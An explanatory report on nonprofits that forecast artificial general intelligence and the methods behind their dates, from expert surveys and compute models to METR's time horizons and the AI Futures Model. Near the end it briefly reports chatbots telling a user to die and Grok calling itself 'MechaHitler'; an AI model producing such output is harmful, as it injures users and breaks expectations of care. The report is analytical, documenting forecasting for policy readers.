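# How nonprofits that forecast artificial general intelligence try to influence governments and AI developers

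## The organisations and what they forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI systems would be doing all of AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He heads the AI Futures Project, one of a handful of nonprofits that estimate when AI will reach such milestones and then try to get governments and AI companies to act on the estimates.

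Most of the estimates concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people can, or superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The arrival date matters because it limits which preparations are still possible. In ten years a legislature can pass a licensing law, hire inspectors and find out what the law got wrong, whereas in two years it might struggle even to pass the law. Katja Grace gave much the same reason for studying the question in the first post on the AI Impacts blog, in January 2015. She wrote that a society with seven years to prepare is in a very different position from one with longer.

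### Groups that put dates on AGI

Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until he broke with it in mid-2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project lists seven staff, two of whom mostly handle operations and communications. It has produced a mathematical model of AI progress (the AI Futures Model), the scenario *AI 2027*, a role-playing exercise, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario that illustrates its recommendation to US policymakers. The recommendation is to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project hopes to help policymakers, AI companies, entrepreneurs, safety researchers and the general public. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in the role-playing exercise, along with congressional staffers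 and journalists, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*.

AI Impacts is older and also very small. Grace co-founded it and leads its research, and it is best known for collecting other people's forecasts. It worked with colleagues at Yale and Oxford to survey machine learning researchers, and the resulting paper was among the most discussed journal articles of 2017. Grace and her co-authors have repeated the survey since, and policy analysts who want to know what "experts" think about AGI usually cite one of these surveys.

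The Forecasting Research Institute came out of academic work on prediction. Its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, helped establish rigorous standards for scoring forecasts and was one of its core team of six when it announced its launch. The institute says it works with policymakers and nonprofits to design forecasting tools, which it tests in large experiments. Its main product on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same experts repeatedly answer questions about AI. The institute also compares experts with superforecasters, generalists who have done unusually well on short-range questions that have already resolved.

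### Groups that measure what AI can do

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It became an organisation in April 2022 and had 13 staff that year, equal to nine full-time posts. It maintains databases of the inputs to AI (chips, data centres, investment, and the computation used to train each model) and runs its own tests of new models, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI presents itself as neutral, with no policy agenda, and wants governments and entrepreneurs to use its data as a starting point. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has been a partner.

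METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, another safety nonprofit. It studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is larger than most of the groups here, with 27 technical staff and six in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR found in a 2025 paper that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. It also assesses risks at AI companies, with their cooperation, and publishes the results for the public, governments and the companies.

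The line between measuring and forecasting is blurry. A time horizon is a measurement, but extending the trend until it reaches tasks of a month or a year, as people often do, produces a forecast. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that one of its researchers has published a model of when AI research will be almost fully automated, a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Epoch described itself in 2022 as a group "forecasting the development of transformative Artificial Intelligence". The difference still matters to anyone deciding how much to trust a number, because another laboratory can rerun a test this month to check the result, while nobody can yet check a predicted date in the 2030s.

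### Groups that mainly advise

RAND is a large American research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s, and AGI is a small part of its work. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulated crises for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. A separate RAND centre produced *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the forecasting field. The review endorses no date for AGI and addresses its advice on how to use forecasts mainly to US officials. Language models drafted most of the prose, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it.

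The Centre for Future Generations does similar work for European institutions. According to its *Our mission*, two entrepreneurs, Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot, conceived it in 2021, and it set up its headquarters in Brussels in 2023. It says it has nearly 30 experts and fellows, who cover biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions as well as AI. Its main product on AGI is a set of scenarios for policymakers, which it says are not predictions. It also briefs officials in private. The centre has since moved its advanced AI work to Arq, a new independent foundation led by Max Reddel, who had directed the programme. It explained in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that preparing for AGI had become a mainstream concern in the European institutions and deserved its own organisation. Most references to the centre's AI work therefore mean work that Arq now continues.

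Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about an AI race, in which players act as governments and technology companies. Academic researchers developed it, and a small charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, runs it for decision-makers. The game aims to show players how their choices look to the other players, rather than tell them when AGI will arrive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the oldest of the specialist groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It spent most of its history on the mathematics of making AI safe. Its technical governance team now studies how governments could agree to limit AI development and check that everyone complies.

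The AI Futures Project does not fit under any one of these headings, since it forecasts dates, writes scenarios, runs exercises and recommends policy. This range makes it a good test case and also gives critics a lot to dispute. Someone who doubts its forecasts has a reason to doubt its recommendations too, whereas RAND's advice about preparing for several dates can be sensible even if RAND is quite wrong about the date.

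### What counts as AGI

Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They also list seven other definitions in circulation. Some are based on breadth of ability. For instance, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors adapted tests of human cognition to give AI systems an AGI score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Others are based on consequences, such as "transformative AI", which originally meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could meet one of these definitions years before it meets another.

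The large expert surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines outperform humans at every task. This is a far higher bar than "most economically valuable work". But elsewhere in the same review, Sarma and colleagues use HLMI in an older sense, to mean machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could meet this definition and still do worse work than a good surgeon, novelist or plumber.

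Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the survey that Grace and her co-authors ran in 2023, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116, 69 years later, for "full automation of labor". The gap seems inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones, so it seems likelier that many of them had not reconciled their two answers. Either way, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact year.

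The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones, which are easier to picture. One is the automated coder, which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This requires more than AI writing most of the code. Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but such a company may still need its engineers to decide what to build and to notice when the code is wrong. Automating all of AI research, the milestone in his testimony, is harder still, since the AI would also have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo described superintelligence to the senators as AI that is better than the best humans at everything "while also being faster and cheaper", a condition about cost that many definitions leave out.

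Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Two people can agree on a definition and still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- A capability exists. Some AI system can do the thing, probably inside the company that built it, and outsiders may not know.
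- The capability is in use, as part of widely used products or ordinary work.
- Society changes. The effects show up in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast social change. So, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gap between AGI and its economic effects could be much longer than 15 years. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond. The same lag after AGI in 2030 would put the economic effects between 2050 and 2070.

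People disagree about whether AI will repeat that history. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, while software reaches users over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. But reorganising a hospital around a chatbot is much harder than signing up for one.

Each stage calls for a different response. A system that can design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if only one company has it, so a government that waits for economic statistics before acting on security will act too late. Retraining programmes can wait for changes in the labour market. Kokotajlo's 2028 date refers to the first stage and is not a prediction of mass unemployment by that year.

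### Medians and modes

A timeline, in this field, is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. People rarely quote the whole distribution. They quote the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance, or else the mode, the single most likely date. Suppose a forecaster's timeline for AGI looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Period | Chance AGI arrives in this period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
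|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 8% | 44% |
| 2031 | 6% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2040, or never | 25% | – |

The mode is 2028, the only year with a probability as high as 16%. The median is the end of 2031. AGI cannot arrive much sooner than next year but could take a very long time, so the distribution has a long right tail, which makes the median later without changing the mode.

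A journalist could correctly write that this forecaster "thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AGI", but most readers would be surprised to learn that she gives a 76% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2028. Reaching 2029 without AGI would not refute her forecast. *AI 2027* caused similar confusion because its authors built the story around their most likely year, and their medians were later. Kokotajlo's statement to the Senate, by contrast, gave a median.

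The median also doesn't show how likely AGI is to arrive much earlier. Another forecaster could have the same 2031 median but give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, instead of 24%. For a government deciding whether to have an emergency plan ready by then, this difference matters more than the shared median. Sarma and colleagues compare short AGI timelines to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they think it unlikely.

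### From a forecast to a decision

Officials have tended to underuse forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest this is partly because an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns very little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. These nonprofits therefore add steps between the forecast and the decision they hope to influence. They turn the forecast into a scenario or an exercise, so that people can see what the forecast date would mean for them, and then draw a recommendation from it. Someone then has to get the recommendation to a decision-maker, who decides whether to act on it.

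The AI Futures Project has attempted every step open to it. Its model produces the dates, *AI 2027* and the exercise turn them into events, Plan A recommends a policy, and Kokotajlo met legislators at the Senate hearing. Other groups take only some of these steps. METR supplies measurements that other people use in their forecasts, while the Centre for Future Generations started with scenarios and took them to officials in Brussels.

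This chain can fail at any step. A good forecast can lead to a far-fetched scenario, and a sensible recommendation can go unread. An official can also accept the forecast date but reject the advice because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, two people with identical forecasts may want different things and face different constraints. The last step is the hardest for outsiders to judge, since a government that did what a nonprofit recommended may have been about to do it anyway.

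## How the forecasts are made

Some forecasters ask people when they expect AGI. Others find a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power used to train AI, and estimate when it will reach a level that matters. As of late 2026, the two approaches give dates more than twenty years apart. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AGI around 2050, if it arrives this century, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027.

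### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts emails thousands of people who have recently published at leading machine learning venues and asks them when they expect various milestones. It published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

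In the 2023 round, some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, while others gave probabilities for fixed dates. To turn these replies into a single date, Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average crossed 50%. Someone who expects high-level machine intelligence to take a thousand years still counts under this method, but can't delay the result by centuries.

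In the latest survey, the date for HLMI, which here also requires the machines to be cheaper than people, is 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The date for the automation of every occupation is 2098, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey still can't explain the gap between the two dates. Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same definition differently can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is more than the HLMI date moved between the last two surveys.

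The low response rate may matter less than it seems to, since Grace and her co-authors found in 2023 that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. Companies at the frontier now publish less at academic venues, so the survey probably under-represents the people who have seen the newest models. Those people may also be too optimistic about their own work, so it isn't clear whether under-representing them makes the forecast date too early or too late. The answers were also old by the time they were published, since respondents gave them in December 2024, before METR had published its first paper on time horizons.

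### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute puts its questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also puts them separately to superforecasters and members of the public, because publishing machine learning papers doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The panel keeps the same members for three years, so if the answers change, it is more likely because members changed their minds than because different people replied.

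The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

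Many people will quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 if it does at 50%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, since the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year, but it shows that the panel is more sceptical than its headline forecast.

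The question also requires panelists to predict one another's judgments. This gives the Forecasting Research Institute a way to settle the question, since no official body will ever certify that AGI has arrived. But a respondent who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it should answer with a later year. Similar wording in the panel's first report, in a question about scenarios for AI progress by 2030, led to a mistake. Readers commenting on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the problem, and the institute revised the report.

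A policymaker who hears only a panel's median forecast, such as "experts say 2050", may also think the experts agree more than they do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Models based on computing power

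Before 2025, the most influential models were based on the amount of computation needed to train an AI system. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known one, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how much somebody would be willing to spend. In her model, TAI becomes likely once the largest affordable training run exceeds the required amount of computation. Her median estimate for its arrival was about 2050.

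The hardest part was estimating how much computation would be required, and Cotra based her estimates on biology. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession, a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. But evolution also had to produce a brain that could learn, and the computation in all the nervous systems along the way comes to something like 10^41 operations. These two estimates, which Cotra called anchors, differ by a factor of 10^17. She put most of her weight on estimates in between, based on how much data a neural network of roughly brain-like size would need. Someone who accepted the same facts about computer chips but weighted the anchors differently could move the forecast date by decades.

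Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in 2023. In his model, AI starts to do some of the research that improves algorithms and chips, and the better AI that results does more of that research. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Model uses the same kind of loop.

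Epoch AI later replaced the biological anchors with scaling laws, the measured relationship between the computation used in training and a model's performance. Someone still had to decide what level of performance would count as transformative. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the method's default inputs gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. Epoch AI got those inputs by extending historical trends, and they did not represent its staff's considered view.

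Sarma and colleagues think computing trends are informative because they follow from the economics of hardware, but they complain that nobody has independently validated the influential forecasting models. Trends in chips help predict how much computation people will be able to afford in 2030, but are much less useful for predicting what an AI trained with it will be able to do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

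METR's time horizon is a more direct measure of what AI can do. METR assembles software tasks that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR sets the task's length from the times of those who succeed. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of making a Python program run faster on a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR then runs an AI agent on every task several times and records how often it succeeds.

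A model nearly always succeeds at the shortest tasks and nearly always fails at the longest. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The 80% horizon is always shorter, often several times shorter, because tasks must be fairly easy for a model to succeed at them 80% of the time.

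An AI's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the AI can work before it fails. An AI with a three-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person three hours, and it may fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It has few long tasks because timing one requires finding a skilled engineer and paying for days of work. Once a model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, its 50% horizon lies near or beyond the end of the data, where a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. The 80% horizon stays within the measured range for longer, which is one reason forecasters now prefer it. On 8 May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

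Some difficulties would remain even with better tasks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that time horizons will stop being very meaningful beyond about a month at 80% reliability. Month-long projects rarely consist of one problem with a clear end. People working on them ask colleagues for help, change the goal, and discover that a customer wanted something else. METR's tasks also have to be self-contained enough to score, unlike most office work.

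### Extending the trend

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon that the milestone requires. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required horizon to the current one.

The 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about 9.3 times (log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1)). That takes 37 months at four months per doubling, or 65 months at seven. If an automated coder needs three working years, the horizon has to double 10.9 times.

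| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | Turn of 2029 to 2030 | Autumn 2032 |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and the faster estimates come from recent models. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, cut his from 5.5 to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgment that no measurement could have settled, but it matters less than the first. With a four-month doubling time, tripling the required horizon delays the forecast by six months,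 whereas lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays it by more than two years.

The table is simplified: it uses a constant doubling time for the horizon over several years and leaves out the effect of AI on AI research. In April, Kokotajlo used the same doubling time and requirement, but his median for the automated coder was mid-2028, about a year before the date in the table. The difference comes from terms in the AI Futures Model that the table omits.

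### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its current model in December 2025 to replace the ones behind *AI 2027*. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

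The model starts with the current horizon and doubling time, then links the horizon to effective compute rather than to time. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the chips doubles effective compute. If investment in data centres slows, effective compute grows more slowly and the forecast date becomes later, whereas the dates in the table don't account for such a slowdown.

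If the "doubling difficulty growth factor" is 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes a smaller increase than the last. To illustrate in calendar time, if the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. At that rate, 9.3 doublings take about 25 months instead of 37, which moves the forecast arrival of the automated coder from mid-2029 to mid-2028. It also means that infinitely many doublings take 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029.

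The argument for an infinite horizon is that someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a twelve-month one, because both need the same ability to plan, notice errors and recover from them. An AI that acquired those abilities might progress quite suddenly from projects that take months to projects that take years. The argument against is that the measured trend has looked roughly exponential over long stretches, and a few years of data can't show whether that is about to change.

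METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that this disputed factor alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. For that note, a METR researcher counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and built an alternative with eight. He admired the attempt at detail but thought that a complex model could be more sensitive to its assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. His model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

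The model includes a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks. This increases the combined coding labour of AI and humans, which speeds up the search for better algorithms, and those algorithms raise effective compute further. Later, AI also improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimate the gap between a median researcher's taste and a top researcher's at a factor of about four. The team has since added to the model the time it takes to retrain an AI on new algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

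The program runs many times with different values drawn for the uncertain parameters, which gives a distribution of dates. The forecasters then adjust it by hand. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. The published forecast is therefore an opinion informed by the model, and two people using the same model can publish different dates. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

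### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026 the team had lost some confidence in the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods for estimating how much effective compute the milestone requires, and each forecaster now chooses how to weight the three methods.

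The forecasters' preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for that difference, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

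It is easier to estimate the required level here than with time horizons, but much harder to estimate the current level. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers are unchanged, a current uplift of 4 leads to a forecast of an automated coder in September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 leads to a forecast of spring 2030. People are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them, and employees of AI companies have more reason than most to be enthusiastic about AI tools.

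The other new anchor is revenue. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is hard to fake, but it also depends on prices and on how a company divides its chips between customers and research, so it is a fairly indirect measure of how well AI can program.

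Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if three different people had chosen the inputs. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. They also say their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it.

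### The forecast of November 2026

For the newest forecast, METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. Staff using the best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, a much larger gain than the increase in the models' rate of improvement.

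Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which roughly accounts for the estimate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

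They responded by trying several methods. Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. Extending the employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027. They also returned to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

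All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. At the Senate hearing six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had still estimated a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

The February date calls for caution because it comes from the small fraction of runs that happened to match the new evidence. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, selecting those runs will not correct the error. Lifland and colleagues had not settled on an explanation for the miss, and published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. The input is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, with 80% of the speedup still due to AI, AI's contribution would be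 only about 1.24 times. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Some people who expect fast progress were not fully persuaded. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". He thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a serious possibility.

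### Why the dates are decades apart

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 answers, via Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Same survey | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
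| Same panel, superforecasters | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| METR research note, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |

Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from their different milestones. An automated coder has to replace the software engineers at one AI company. The panel's AGI also has to beat very good lawyers, accountants and architects, at a limited price and in a product that customers can buy, and most of the panel has to agree that it has. An automated coder in 2029 would be compatible with the panel's AGI in the 2040s if other professions turned out to be much harder to automate than programming.

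The doubling time accounts for much of the rest. When the panel's spring survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but gave only a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the two answers imply that each doubling after 2026 will take well over two years. The institute asked the questions separately and didn't require the answers to be consistent. At two years per doubling, the one-year horizon in the worked example arrives in early 2045 instead of mid-2029. With a harder milestone as well, a forecast of 2050 is no longer surprising.

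The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about politics. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as it can. The panelists had to forecast what would actually happen, in a world where a government might restrict AI, a war might interrupt the chip supply, or companies might agree to slow down.

None of this explains why the experts expect the trend to slow so sharply. The eight-hour question concerned one benchmark with one definition. The superforecasters' median was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A panelist could give answers like the experts' because they expected money or training data to run short by 2028, or because they distrusted exponential curves.

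## How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can score these dates yet, because AGI has not arrived and most of the dates are still in the future. Even its arrival would give only limited evidence of who forecasts well, because it will happen at most once. You can check a weather forecaster who often gives a 70% chance of rain by counting how many of a hundred such days were wet. If AGI comes in 2030, forecasters whose medians were 2028 and 2033 can both claim to have been about right, and many people will deny that the system is AGI.

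Smaller predictions are easier to score. Some, such as predictions of a benchmark score or a company's revenue at the end of 2025, can be checked now that their deadlines have passed. Anyone can also compare a dated scenario with events and estimate how far the world is ahead of it or behind it. Good results on these tests suggest that a forecaster understands current progress in AI. They are weaker evidence that the forecaster is right about AGI, since much of the disagreement is over whether current trends will continue.

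### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project included specific figures in its scenario *AI 2027*, and in February 2026 it checked the ones for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that, overall, progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so this takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this it put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

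The average covers some large differences:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

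The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, whereas averaging by category gives 58–66%. The team preferred the lower figures because it is much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much companies will have.

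The team was still grading its own work. It found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on pace, but admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario was published. Another passage predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot had told a user to die. Then Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The team called this a potential counterexample but left the question open, because users had partly prompted the behaviour. A less sympathetic grader would probably have counted it as a miss. It would be unfair, though, to mark the scenario down for every wrong detail. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story needed some goals for its fictional AIs and any specific choice was unlikely,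 so the team had given the ones it wrote perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. But according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it had also removed old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The SWE-bench prediction had been one of the least accurate, so some of the improvement may have come from the new list rather than from faster progress. The team also named two failures. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and a survey measuring how much the public cares about AI had shown no change, though the team wondered whether it had picked a bad survey.

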